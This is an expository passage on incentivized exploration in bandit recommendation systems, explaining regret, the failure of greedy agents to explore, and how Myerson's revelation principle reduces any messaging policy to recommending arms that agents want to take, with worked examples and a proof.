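# Myerson's revelation principle in bandit recommendations: why a principal need only recommend arms that agents want to take

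## Why a recommender must persuade people to explore

Incentivized exploration is a problem studied in both economics and machine learning. People arrive one after another and choose among the same few options, and an adviser sees how each choice turned out. Somebody has to try the less familiar options, or nobody will learn whether they are better. The adviser cannot order anyone to do so and does not pay anyone for it, so it can influence people only through what it tells them. Much of the theory rests on the economist Roger Myerson's revelation principle, which in this setting implies that the adviser loses nothing by just recommending an option to each person, as long as that person does best by taking it.

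### The bandit problem

A traveller has a hundred evenings in a town with two restaurants and learns about a restaurant only by eating there. Exploitation means choosing the restaurant that looks better on current information. Exploration means trying the other one to learn about it, at the risk of a bad dinner.

A learner who only exploits can get stuck on the worse option after trying each option once. Suppose a traveller eats once at each of two restaurants, has a bad meal (worth 0) at the better one and a good meal (worth 1) at the worse one, and from then on always picks the restaurant with the higher average. The better restaurant's average stays at 0 and the other's stays above 0, so the traveller never returns to the better one. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives this as the classic case against pure exploitation.

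The general problem is called the "multi-armed bandit", after a gambler who faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. The available actions are therefore called "arms". According to Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, the problem was first applied to designing medical trials that yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible. Websites now face the same problem when they choose headlines, prices or advertisements.

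Two arms are enough for most of what follows. Arm 1 has mean reward μ₁ and arm 2 has mean reward μ₂, both between 0 and 1 and both unknown at the start. There are T rounds, with one choice in each. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the better arm:

R(T) = T · max(μ₁, μ₂) − E[total reward over the T rounds]

Here E[·] is the expected value, the average over everything random. If the arms are worth 0.8 and 0.6 and the traveller picks the worse one on ten evenings out of a hundred, regret is 10 × 0.2 = 2. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over a prior, a probability distribution that describes what people believe about μ₁ and μ₂ before the first outcome.

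The growth of regret with T matters most. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner loses a fixed amount per round. A much better method alternates between the arms until the data separate them with high confidence, then plays only the arm that did better. Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, proves that this method's regret grows only about as fast as √T in the worst case, and no method can beat that rate apart from logarithmic factors. Over 10,000 rounds √T is 100, or 0.01 per round, and over a million rounds it is 1,000, or 0.001 per round.

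### When the agents choose and the principal only talks

Now the traveller is replaced by a stream of strangers who each dine once. Each of these agents wants the best dinner for themselves and gains nothing from what later diners learn. The adviser, or principal, might be a review site such as Yelp or a navigation service such as Waze, where the arms are routes. Before the first round, μ₁ and μ₂ are drawn from the prior, and the principal announces a messaging policy, which is a rule for choosing a message based on what it has seen so far and perhaps a coin flip. Each round t then runs as follows.

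1. The principal picks a message according to its policy.
2. Agent t arrives, reads the message and chooses arm 1 or arm 2.
3. The agent collects a reward between 0 and 1, a random draw whose mean is μ₁ or μ₂ depending on the arm.
4. The principal observes the arm and the reward. The other agents do not.

Each agent knows the prior, the policy and their own place in the queue, but knows only what the message reveals about earlier rounds. Assuming that earlier agents reasoned the same way, the agent calculates each arm's expected reward given the message and chooses the arm with the higher one, or arm 1 if they are equal. The prior means μ₁⁰ and μ₂⁰ are the expected values of μ₁ and μ₂ before any data. We assume μ₁⁰ ≥ μ₂⁰, so an agent with no other information chooses arm 1.

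Slivkins assumes that the principal wants to maximize the agents' total reward, which may not hold for a company that earns more from one restaurant than from another. Under this assumption, the principal and the agents together act like a single bandit algorithm that chooses arms and collects rewards. We can therefore evaluate a messaging policy by its regret, as we would any bandit algorithm.

### Conditional expectations

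The proofs in this field lean on one fact about averages, and a small case shows it. Suppose μ₁ is either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal probability, so that μ₁⁰ = 0.6. A dinner at restaurant 1 is good (reward 1) with probability μ₁ and bad (reward 0) otherwise. After two dinners, Bayes' rule gives a new expected value of μ₁:

| Good dinners out of two | Probability | Expected value of μ₁ |
|---|---|---|
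| 2 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

The last column is the conditional expectation of μ₁ given the two dinners. Before the dinners, this expectation is random, and its average is 0.40 × 0.72 + 0.40 × 0.56 + 0.20 × 0.44 = 0.6, the prior mean. Evidence can move beliefs up or down, but the expected change beforehand is zero.

The same rule holds for a listener who learns less than the speaker knows. Suppose the principal saw both dinners and reports only "at least one was good". The listener's expected value of μ₁ is the average of 0.72 and 0.56, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.64, the same value we get by working directly from the prior. In general, the law of iterated expectations says that E[ E[X | Y] | Z ] = E[X | Z] whenever the coarser information Z depends only on Y and on coin flips unrelated to X. An agent who hears a vague message can therefore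 average over everything the principal might have seen.

### What happens when everyone sees everything

A principal could publish the full history of arms and rewards and let people decide for themselves. Each agent would then take the arm that looks best on the evidence so far, so the population as a whole would run the greedy algorithm, which exploits in every round. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018) describes recommendation systems that show every review to every consumer in the same way.

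The failure to explore is clearest when rewards are fixed. Suppose restaurant 1 gives the same reward μ₁ every time, again either 0.8 or 0.4. Restaurant 2 gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability and independently of restaurant 1, so μ₂⁰ = 0.5. Agent 1 chooses restaurant 1 because its expected reward is 0.6. If the reward turns out to be 0.8, agent 2 also chooses restaurant 1, since restaurant 2's expected reward is only 0.5. Every later agent does the same because no new information arrives. In general, with fixed rewards and independent arms, nobody tries arm 2 once μ₁ turns out to be above μ₂⁰.

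In this town that happens half the time, and in half of those cases restaurant 2 would have paid 1, so each later agent loses 0.2. Over all cases, Bayesian regret is 0.05T + 0.25, a little over 50 for a thousand agents. A planner who could order agent 2 into restaurant 2 and send everyone afterwards to the better restaurant would have a total regret of 0.5, however many agents came. But when restaurant 1 has just paid 0.8, agent 2 would give up an expected 0.3 so that 998 later agents could each gain an expected 0.1.

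Greedy agents can fail to explore even when rewards are noisy. Slivkins states a general theorem, which Mark Sellke proved: if every agent sees the full history, then with probability at least μ₁⁰ − μ₂⁰ no agent ever tries arm 2. The theorem holds for any number of rounds and any prior, including priors under which the arms are correlated. Researchers had known for decades that greedy choice fails in special cases, but they had no result this general.

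The proof uses Zₜ = E[μ₁ − μ₂ | history before round t], the expected advantage of arm 1 given the history so far. Agents choose arm 2 only when Zₜ drops below zero. By the law of iterated expectations, the expected value of Zₜ₊₁ given the history before round t is Zₜ, so Z is a martingale, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game.

Suppose the game stops in the first round in which somebody chooses arm 2, or after round T if nobody does. By the optional stopping theorem, a fair game with a fixed deadline stays fair under any such stopping rule, so the average value of Z when the game stops is still its starting value, μ₁⁰ − μ₂⁰. If somebody chose arm 2, Z is at most zero. If nobody did, Z is at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average is therefore at most the probability that nobody ever chose arm 2, so that probability is at least μ₁⁰ − μ₂⁰.

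For the two restaurants, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of failure is at least 0.1, but the same argument gives a higher lower bound. While restaurant 2 remains untried, restaurant 1's expected advantage cannot exceed 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the chance that nobody tries restaurant 2 is at least 0.1/0.3, or one third, even if the quality of individual dinners is noisy. The theorem's bound is weak when the arms' prior means are close, and it is zero when they are equal.

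### From one failure to regret in proportion to T

Never trying arm 2 causes regret only if arm 2 is better. Whether agents ever try restaurant 2 depends on the outcomes at restaurant 1, which carry no information about restaurant 2 when the arms are independent. So in the noisy version of the example, the probability that nobody tries restaurant 2 and that its reward would have been 1 is at least ⅓ × ½ = ⅙. In that event agents never discover their mistake, because only a visit could reveal restaurant 2's quality, and each of them loses at least 0.2. Bayesian regret is therefore at least T/30.

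Slivkins extends this argument to all independent priors that give positive probability to every interval in [0, 1], provided the arms' prior means differ. Regret is then at least c · T, where the constant c depends only on the prior. The constant can be small, but the average loss per agent does not approach zero as the number of agents grows.

This differs from the herding that economists usually study, in which information is lost because people see others' choices but not their private reasons. Here, as Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bandit Social Learning*, every agent sees everything and the crowd still fails, because nobody produces the missing information. They also study agents who lean towards optimism about arms with little data. The lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as optimism rises, but for any fixed degree of optimism,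 regret still grows in proportion to T.

Greedy choice sometimes succeeds. Slivkins and colleagues show that, for problems with a known structure and finitely many possible reward patterns, it succeeds exactly when learning a worse arm's mean is enough to show that the arm is worse. For instance, if diners know that μ₁ and μ₂ add up to 1, a diner who learns that μ₁ is 0.4 can infer that the other restaurant's mean is 0.6. Without such a link, greedy choice can stay on an inferior arm forever. Variety among people can also help. When rewards depend linearly on users' observable characteristics and those characteristics differ enough, people with different needs try different arms, so exploration happens without anyone intending it.

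Even people who come back a few times, and so can benefit from what they find, can explore too little on their own. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) analyses agents who each make a short run of decisions, with two arms, good-or-bad rewards and a small cost for each try. For every fixed length of run, Bayesian regret still grows in proportion to T. The agents explore only as far as it benefits them within their own few rounds, and the group can still give up on the better arm.

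### What the principal has to work with

A principal that publishes everything cannot persuade agents to explore, because each agent then knows as much as it does. If it keeps the history to itself, it knows more than any one agent, because it has collected the experience of many. Agents know this, so they realize that a message favouring arm 2 may well reflect bad results from arm 1. That possibility gives them a selfish reason to follow the recommendation.

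In the example of the restaurants with fixed rewards, suppose the principal sends agent 2 to restaurant 2 whenever restaurant 1 gave agent 1 a reward of 0.4, and one time in five when it gave 0.8. Agent 2 hears only the suggestion and works out that restaurant 1 now has an expected reward of about 0.47, against 0.5 for restaurant 2, so agent 2 goes to restaurant 2. Restaurant 2 gets its first visitor 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, and the principal can use what that visitor finds in every later round. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) shows that a principal can use this kind of information advantage to reach asymptotically optimal regret.

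Instead of suggesting an arm, the principal could publish an average score, the last ten reviews, a count of unhappy diners, a paragraph of advice, or any of these at random. With two arms and dinners that are either good or bad, there are about a million possible histories after ten rounds. A messaging policy must assign a message to each history, and the vocabulary of messages is unlimited, so the principal cannot search through all the policies one by one. It needs to know which messages it has to consider.

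## What Myerson's revelation principle says

Economists who studied auctions, taxes and employment contracts also faced too many possibilities. Whoever writes the rules can choose among countless sets of rules, and the people who must live with them know things that the rule-maker does not. Under the revelation principle, which several theorists found in the 1970s, the rule-maker can consider only a small, simple family of rules and still achieve any result that other rules could achieve.

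### Truthful reports

A mechanism is any set of rules that turns people's messages and choices into an outcome, such as an auction or a vote. Each person has private information and a strategy, which is a plan for how to behave given that information. Strategies form an equilibrium when nobody expects to gain by changing their own while the others keep to theirs. A direct mechanism asks people only for their private information and computes the outcome from their answers. According to the revelation principle, any outcome people reach in an equilibrium of any mechanism can also be reached in a direct mechanism where everyone reports truthfully in equilibrium.

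Suppose two people bid for a painting in sealed envelopes, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each knows what the painting is worth to them, and thinks the other's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. A bidder who values the painting at $80 and honestly bids $80 gains nothing by winning. In equilibrium, each bids half their value. Against a rival who does this, a bid of b wins with probability b/50, so the $80 bidder expects to gain (80 − b) × b/50, which reaches its maximum of $32 at b = 40.

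Now suppose the auctioneer asks bidders to report their values, then halves each report and enters the result as a bid. If the $80 bidder tells the truth, the auctioneer enters a bid of $40, and the bidder's expected gain is $32, as before. Reporting $60 would lead to a bid of $30 and reporting $100 to a bid of $50, and either would reduce the expected gain to $30. No lie can help, because every report leads to a bid that the bidder could have made in the original auction, where $40 was the best bid.

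The same argument works for any mechanism. The new mechanism takes each person's report, works out what someone with that information would have done in the old equilibrium, and applies the old rules to those actions. Lying to the new mechanism has the same result as acting in the old one like someone with different information. People could already do that in the old equilibrium, and it was no better for them than their own strategy.

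The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, credits the first version of the principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973, for strategies that are best whatever other people do. Several researchers, including Myerson in 1979, independently extended the result to Bayesian equilibrium, in which people maximize their expected gain given probabilistic beliefs about what others know. The Academy adds that direct mechanisms are easier to optimize over but are not meant to describe real institutions. Once researchers have found the best direct mechanism, they can look for a realistic institution that achieves the same outcome.

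Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, his Nobel lecture, illustrates the use of the principle with a seller and a buyer of a single object. The object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $100 or $20 to the buyer, with equal and independent probabilities, and each knows only their own value. Both can gain from a trade unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. Suppose a mediator asks for both values and, whenever the reports show that both can gain, sets the price halfway between the two reported values. A seller with a value of $0 expects a profit of $30 from telling the truth and $45 from claiming $80, so the plan does not produce honest reports.

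The mediator must sometimes prevent a mutually beneficial trade to give both sides a reason to be honest. Consider plans that treat the two sides alike, and call the $0 seller and the $100 buyer "eager". Let q be the probability of trade when exactly one side is eager, and y the eager side's profit from such a trade. Two eager parties always trade at $50. The eager seller then expects a profit of 0.5qy + 25 from telling the truth and 0.5q(100 − y) from lying, so honesty requires q ≤ 25/(50 − y). The reluctant side refuses to trade at a loss, so y can be at most 20. The highest possible q is therefore 5/6, and the parties miss a mutually beneficial trade one time in twelve.

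By the revelation principle, this limit applies to every bargaining procedure that treats the two sides alike, whatever offers, bluffs or deadlines it involves. The best plan also depends on keeping each side's eagerness confidential. An eager seller who learned that the buyer was eager too would claim $80, since a 5/6 chance of selling at $80 is worth more than a certain $50.

### Hidden actions

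People also make choices that no rule-maker can make for them. A manager decides how hard to work, and a diner decides where to eat. In 1982 Myerson extended the principle to cover such choices by giving the mediator a second task. It still collects everyone's private information in confidence, but it now also recommends an action to each person, again in confidence. Two conditions replace the single condition of truthful reporting:

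- Honesty: each person does best by reporting truthfully.
- Obedience: each person does best by taking the recommended action.

The mediator's plan is incentive-compatible, a term Leonid Hurwicz introduced in 1972, if it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest and obedient. Myerson's extended principle is that every equilibrium of every mechanism is equivalent to some incentive-compatible plan. The proof again has the mediator simulate the given equilibrium.

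1. It collects everyone's private information.
2. It computes the message, truthful or not, that each person would have sent in the given equilibrium.
3. It applies the original mechanism to those messages and finds what each person would have heard back.
4. It computes what each person would then have done, including any disobedience, and recommends that action.

Anyone who could gain by lying to this mediator or disobeying it could also have gained by changing their strategy in the original mechanism. In an equilibrium, Myerson writes, "nobody can gain by lying to himself or disobeying his own optimal strategy."

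The mediator must check honesty and obedience together. Consider a patient who exaggerates a pain to obtain a strong drug and then sells it. Lying and then taking the drug would only harm the patient, and a patient who tells the truth gets no strong drug to sell. Only the combination pays. So for every person i, every false report r and every rule δ that converts recommended actions into other actions, the plan must satisfy

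E[uᵢ | i is honest and obedient] ≥ E[uᵢ | i reports r and then follows δ],

where uᵢ is the person's payoff, the expectation is conditional on their true information, and everyone else is honest and obedient.

If there are finitely many actions and types of information, each such condition is a linear inequality in the probabilities of the mediator's recommendations. The best plan is therefore the solution of a linear program, which computers solve routinely. *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022) extends this approach to principals with infinitely many possible actions and to further constraints on the design.

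According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the principal in Myerson's version controls some parts of the outcome and the agents control the rest. The principal carries out its own parts and makes suggestions about the others. In the restaurant problem, the principal only makes suggestions.

### Obedience without reports

When people have no private information, the honesty condition is trivially satisfied. Myerson notes in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* that incentive compatibility is then the same as correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1974. Myerson illustrates this with a game based on one of Aumann's. The payoffs below present it as a story about two drivers who meet at a junction, with driver 1's payoff first in each pair.

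| | Driver 2 gives way | Driver 2 presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 presses on | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Driver 1 gives way | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

Without outside help there are three equilibria. In two, one driver presses on and the other gives way. In the third, each tosses a coin privately and has an expected payoff of 2.5. If they share one coin toss to decide who goes first, each expects 3. A mediator can do better by choosing among the three outcomes other than the crash with equal probability and telling each driver only their own move. Each driver then expects (5 + 4 + 1)/3, or about 3.33.

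Both drivers are willing to obey. A driver who hears "press on" knows that the other will give way, so obeying gives 5 and giving way would give 4. A driver who hears "give way" thinks the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Both choices are then worth 2.5, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying.

This plan depends on each driver hearing only their own instruction. If the mediator announced both, then whenever both drivers were told to give way, each would want to press on and get 5 instead of 4. Publishing every restaurant review similarly weakens diners' incentive to follow recommendations.

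In symbols, let μ(d) be the probability that the mediator selects the combination of actions d. Obedience requires that, for each person i, each action dᵢ that the mediator might recommend to them and each alternative eᵢ,

Σ μ(d) · [uᵢ(d) − uᵢ(d with eᵢ in place of dᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the combinations in which i's action is dᵢ. Dividing by the probability of hearing dᵢ turns this into a comparison of expected payoffs given the recommendation. In a bandit with one agent per round, the corresponding comparison is between the expected rewards of the arms, given that the principal has recommended one of them.

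Agents in the basic bandit model know nothing that the principal doesn't, so they have nothing to report, and "direct revelation" is an odd name for what happens. Private information passes from the principal to the agents, rather than from the bidders to the auctioneer as in the painting auction, and the principal withholds most of it.

The principle guarantees only that obedience is an equilibrium, and there may be others. If driver 2 ignores the mediator and always presses on, driver 1 should always give way, whatever the mediator recommends. This problem does not arise when only one agent acts per round. The first agent's best choice depends only on the prior, so the second agent can work out what the first did, the third can work out how the first two would respond to any message, and so on. Given a tie-breaking rule, each agent therefore has only one rational response to each message.

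### Persuasion and information design

Economists later applied the obedience condition to settings where one person influences another by choosing what information the other receives. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied the case of one sender and one receiver. They proved that the sender can achieve anything possible with any system of messages just by recommending actions that the receiver wants to take.

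The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge initially believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that chance reaches 50 per cent. An investigation that reveals the truth leads to conviction 30 per cent of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It recommends conviction with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and exactly half of the defendants it recommends convicting are guilty, so the judge, who knows how the investigation works, follows the recommendation. The principal in the restaurant example used the same method to get agent 2 to try restaurant 2.

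Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris generalized this in 2016 to games with many players who may already have some information of their own. They defined a Bayes correlated equilibrium as a joint distribution of actions and underlying facts that satisfies obedience, meaning that each player does best by taking the recommended action, given that recommendation and their own information. They proved that these distributions are exactly the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium when players receive some additional information. In a 2019 survey, they explained that an analyst can therefore find every outcome that satisfies the obedience constraints and then pick the one the designer likes best, without describing a system of messages.

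Unlike the prosecutor's evidence, a bandit principal's evidence depends on whether earlier agents followed its recommendations. Each recommendation affects what the principal will know when it makes the next one, so the single-round results are not enough, and the bandit problem requires a version of the principle for games that unfold over time.

### Games with several stages

Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, lets a central mediator exchange messages with the players in every period. In a communication equilibrium, no player expects, at the start of the game, to gain by manipulating reports or actions. Players in such an equilibrium may behave well only because they fear a punishment that nobody would want to carry out. Myerson therefore defined a stricter equilibrium, in which players cannot expect to gain by manipulation even after events that had zero prior probability.

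Myerson called an action codominated if no belief could justify it, given what the player knows and the presumption that others will avoid such actions in the future. He proved that a communication equilibrium meets the stricter standard exactly when it never uses a codominated action.

In the same year Françoise Forges established the full revelation principle for multistage games under ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player's whole strategy is best against the others'. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, explain the idea by giving each player an imaginary assistant. The player reports to the assistant, which deals with the central mediator as the player's equilibrium strategy prescribes and then tells the player what to do. Since the player controls the assistant, the player gains nothing by deceiving it. Merging all the assistants with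 the central mediator gives a single mediator that only recommends actions. Players are still willing to be honest and obedient, because they no longer control their assistants and so have fewer ways to deviate.

For games that unfold over time, economists usually require sequential equilibrium, a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium that David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. Players must act sensibly even after events of probability zero, and their beliefs about such events must be consistent with somebody having made a very unlikely mistake. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that the revelation principle does not hold in general under this requirement.

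One example has two players and a mediator. Player 1 picks A, B or C, and C always lowers her payoff by 3. She then sees a private signal, n or p, with equal probability. The mediator picks A or B, and Player 1 gains 1 if its pick differs from hers. Player 2 learns only whether the picks differed, and may then punish Player 1, which lowers her payoff by 1. Punishing also lowers Player 2's own payoff unless Player 1 chose C and saw p. The mediator wants to recommend A or B to Player 1 at random, pick the same letter itself, and have Player 2 not punish her.

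Player 1 could gain by switching letters, so the threat of punishment after a mismatch must be believable. Player 2 will punish only if he is certain that she chose C and saw p. He can never be certain of this if the mediator can only recommend actions. Player 1 would not obey a recommendation of C, so she would choose it only by mistake. After such a mistake, she would report whichever signal made punishment least likely, whether she had seen n or p. Player 2 therefore learns nothing about the signal from an instruction to punish, and he cannot assign more than a 50 per cent probability to her having chosen C and seen p.

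One extra message solves the problem. With a tiny probability 1/k, the mediator gives Player 1 a "free pass", a promise to disregard her later reports, so she has nothing to lose by admitting that she chose C and saw p. When Player 2 is told to punish, one explanation is that the mediator issued a pass, Player 1 chose C by mistake, and the mediator broke its promise after her honest report. Each of these three mistakes has probability 1/k, so together they have probability of about 1/k³. The other explanation, that Player 1 chose C by mistake without a pass, has probability of about 1/k⁴. As k grows, Player 2 becomes certain of the first explanation and is willing to punish. The pass is never used in equilibrium, but the outcome depends on the possibility of using it.

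Despite this failure, the set of achievable outcomes is not much larger than the one Myerson described. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that an outcome is achievable in sequential equilibrium, with some system of messages, exactly when it is achievable in a Nash equilibrium where agents report honestly, follow recommendations and avoid codominated actions. A designer can therefore compute the achievable outcomes from recommendations alone, though implementing some of them may require one extra message.

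### Agents who act only once

This trouble doesn't arise in the basic bandit model. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that the revelation principle holds for sequential equilibrium in what they call social learning games. In these games, chance fixes an unknown state at the start, each player acts in only one period and receives no signal before then, and each player's payoff depends only on the state and their own action. In the bandit model, the state is the pair of mean rewards, and each agent's expected reward depends only on those means and the arm they choose.

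In the failing example, Player 1's incentives depend on what Player 2 would do after a surprise, but a diner's incentives don't depend on what later diners do. Suppose agent 3 ignores a recommendation and the principal then sends agent 4 a message it would never otherwise have sent. Agent 4's response cannot change agent 3's dinner, so we can replace any unreasonable response by agent 4 with a sensible one without changing anyone else's incentives. Every Nash equilibrium outcome is therefore also a sequential equilibrium outcome. The result still holds if players believe that the mediator never makes mistakes, an assumption that fits a principal that is a computer program following a fixed policy.

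Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof filled a small gap in the bandit literature. In 2014, Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Motty Perry published an early model of a planner making recommendations to agents who each act once. They cited Myerson to justify considering only recommendations, but did not specify which equilibrium concept they had in mind. The theorem covers their model.

The revelation principle also assumes a single mediator. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that when several principals compete, each can gain by privately telling different agents different things about how its mechanism works. These disclosures can support outcomes that standard mechanisms cannot. Two rival review sites with overlapping users would raise this issue, but the basic bandit model has only one principal.

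Sugaya and Wolitzky also consider only finite games, because sequential equilibrium had no settled definition for infinite ones. Many bandit models let the mean rewards take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the set of states infinite. Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, have since defined sequential equilibrium for infinite games in which information varies continuously with past actions, and proved that such equilibria exist. Bandit theorists can avoid the question, because each agent makes a single choice and cares only about its expected reward, so a direct argument about conditional expectations is enough.

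## From arbitrary messages to recommended arms

Suppose arm 2 is an agent's best choice after message A and also after message B. Then it is still the best choice for an agent who knows only that the message was A or B, because that agent's expected reward from each arm is a weighted average of the arm's expected rewards after A and after B. The principal can therefore replace each message with the name of the arm the agent would choose on hearing it, and agents will choose as they did before. This is the revelation principle for bandit problems.

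### How agents respond to messages

The full argument needs the agents' choice rule in symbols. Slivkins writes it as

aₜ = the arm a with the highest E[μₐ | msgₜ, and agents 1 to t − 1 followed this rule], or arm 1 in a tie

Here msgₜ is the message to agent t, and aₜ is the arm that agent t chooses. The rule refers to itself but is not circular, because agents can work out one another's choices in order, starting with agent 1.

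Let fₜ(m) be the arm that agent t chooses after message m. This function depends on the prior, the policy and the earlier agents' functions, but not on anything that happens during the game, so a principal with enough computing power could work out every fₜ before the first agent arrives. The induced recommendation policy uses these functions in each round t as follows.

1. The principal looks at the history and draws a message m, just as the original policy would.
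2. It keeps m to itself and looks up fₜ(m).
3. It tells agent t only the name of that arm.

If the original policy lets a message depend on earlier messages, the principal keeps a private record of the ones it would have sent.

### An example with three messages

*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) uses two arms, and each arm's reward is drawn once and then stays fixed. Arm 1's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Arm 2's reward is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Agent 1 chooses arm 1 because its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for arm 2, and the principal sees the reward.

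Suppose the original policy sends agent 2 one of three messages about that reward.

| Message | Arm 1's reward | Probability | Arm 1's expected reward | Agent 2 chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | arm 2 |
| Middle | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | arm 1 |
| High | above 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | arm 1 |

"Middle" and "high" lead to the same choice, so the induced policy merges them into "arm 1", and "low" becomes "arm 2". If agent 2 hears "arm 2", it expects 0.2 from arm 1 and 0.4 from arm 2, so it takes arm 2. If it hears "arm 1", it expects (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8)/0.6 = 0.7 from arm 1 and 0.4 from arm 2, so it takes arm 1. Agent 2 now knows less but makes the same choice in every case.

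The reduction is larger in round 3. Suppose the original policy shows agent 3 the whole history. If agent 2 tried arm 2, agent 3 sees both rewards and chooses the better arm. Otherwise agent 3 sees a reward of at least 0.4 from arm 1 and chooses arm 1. There are infinitely many possible histories, since arm 1's reward can be any number between 0 and 1, but the induced policy needs only two messages, one for each arm. It recommends arm 2 only if agent 2 tried it and it gave a reward of 1, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Otherwise it recommends arm 1, whose expected reward is then about 0.56, against 0.29 for arm 2. Agent 3 follows either recommendation, provided that agent 3 believes agent 2 also followed the recommendation it received.

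Merging messages preserves the policy only if they lead to the same arm. If the principal merged "low" with "middle", an agent who heard the merged message would expect (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5)/0.6 = 0.3 from arm 1 and choose arm 2. Agent 2 would then try arm 2 in 60 per cent of cases instead of 40. This change may be better for the group, but it alters the policy. The induced policy reproduces the original, so it never improves on it.

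### The proof

The proof compares the original policy with the induced one round by round. The claim for round t is that the mean rewards, the history and the principal's messages so far, whether sent or kept private, have the same joint distribution under both policies.

The claim is true in round 1, because the means come from the same prior and the history is empty. Suppose it is true at the start of round t. The principal draws message m from the history in the same way under both policies. Agent t hears m and takes arm fₜ(m) under the original policy, but hears only the name of that arm under the induced policy. If the agent takes the recommended arm, the reward comes from the same distribution in both cases, so the claim is also true for round t + 1.

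It remains to prove that agent t obeys. Write recₜ for the recommendation, and suppose it is arm 2. By the law of iterated expectations,

E[μ₂ − μ₁ | recₜ = 2] = Σ P(msgₜ = m | recₜ = 2) · E[μ₂ − μ₁ | msgₜ = m],

where the sum runs over the messages m that would have led agent t to arm 2. The agent chose arm 2 after each of those messages, so every expectation on the right is above zero. Their weighted average is also above zero, and agent t takes arm 2. If the recommendation is arm 1, the same steps show that arm 1 is at least as good as arm 2, and in a tie the agent takes arm 1 anyway.

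Agents can follow this proof themselves, so agent t can assume that earlier agents obeyed. Slivkins uses the same averaging step to prove that every induced policy is Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC), meaning that the recommended arm always has the highest expected reward given the recommendation. He assumes finitely many rewards and messages to keep the mathematics elementary. Continuous rewards need a more general definition of conditional expectation, but the idea is the same.

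The two policies match more closely than the proof requires. If the principal's coin flips and the random reward draws are the same under both, every agent chooses the same arm and collects the same reward.

### Ties

The proof assumed that agents who are indifferent between two arms choose arm 1. It also works with more than two arms if agents choose the lowest-numbered of the tied arms. After each merged message, the recommended arm is then strictly better than every lower-numbered arm and at least as good as every higher-numbered one, and averaging over the messages preserves both relations. Mansour and colleagues assume instead that agents break ties in favour of the recommended arm.

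The choice between these rules matters only when an agent is indifferent between arms. In the example with fixed restaurant rewards, the principal sent agent 2 to restaurant 2 after every reward of 0.4 and after one in five rewards of 0.8. Agent 2 would obey as long as the share of 0.8 rewards was below one in three. At exactly one in three, both restaurants have an expected reward of 0.5, so agent 2's choice depends on the tie-breaking rule. Under Slivkins's rule, the principal can bring the chance of a visit to restaurant 2 arbitrarily close to two thirds but cannot reach it.

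The reduction fails if nobody knows how agents break ties. Chakarov and colleagues give an example where arm 1 always gives a reward of ½ and arm 2's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If agent 1 follows recommendations when the arms are tied, the principal recommends arm 2 and knows both rewards after one round. But if agent 1 may take either arm and nobody can assign probabilities to its choice, agent 2 cannot work out how likely the principal is to know arm 2's reward, so the function f₂ is not defined.

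The principal can still get agent 2 to explore. If agent 1 took arm 2, the principal tells agent 2 the reward. If agent 1 took arm 1, it sends a random number between ½ and 1. A number above ½ is either arm 2's true reward or random, and if it is random, arm 2 is still worth ½ on average, so taking arm 2 is never worse than taking arm 1 and may be better. A number of ½ or less can only be arm 2's true reward, so agent 2 takes arm 1, and the principal already knows both rewards. The principal could also replace every number above ½ with "arm 2" and every other number with "arm 1", and agent 2 would have the same reasons to comply. The principal cannot give agent 1 a strict reason to prefer either arm.

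Chakarov and colleagues also prove a weaker reduction for such cases. An arm is undominated if no other arm is at least as good in every situation the agent considers possible and better in some. When agents have no outside information, any messaging policy under which they may choose any undominated arm can be replaced by a recommendation policy with no higher worst-case regret, provided that they accept every undominated arm it recommends. This last condition matters because agents could reasonably refuse such a recommendation.

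### Earlier statements of the result

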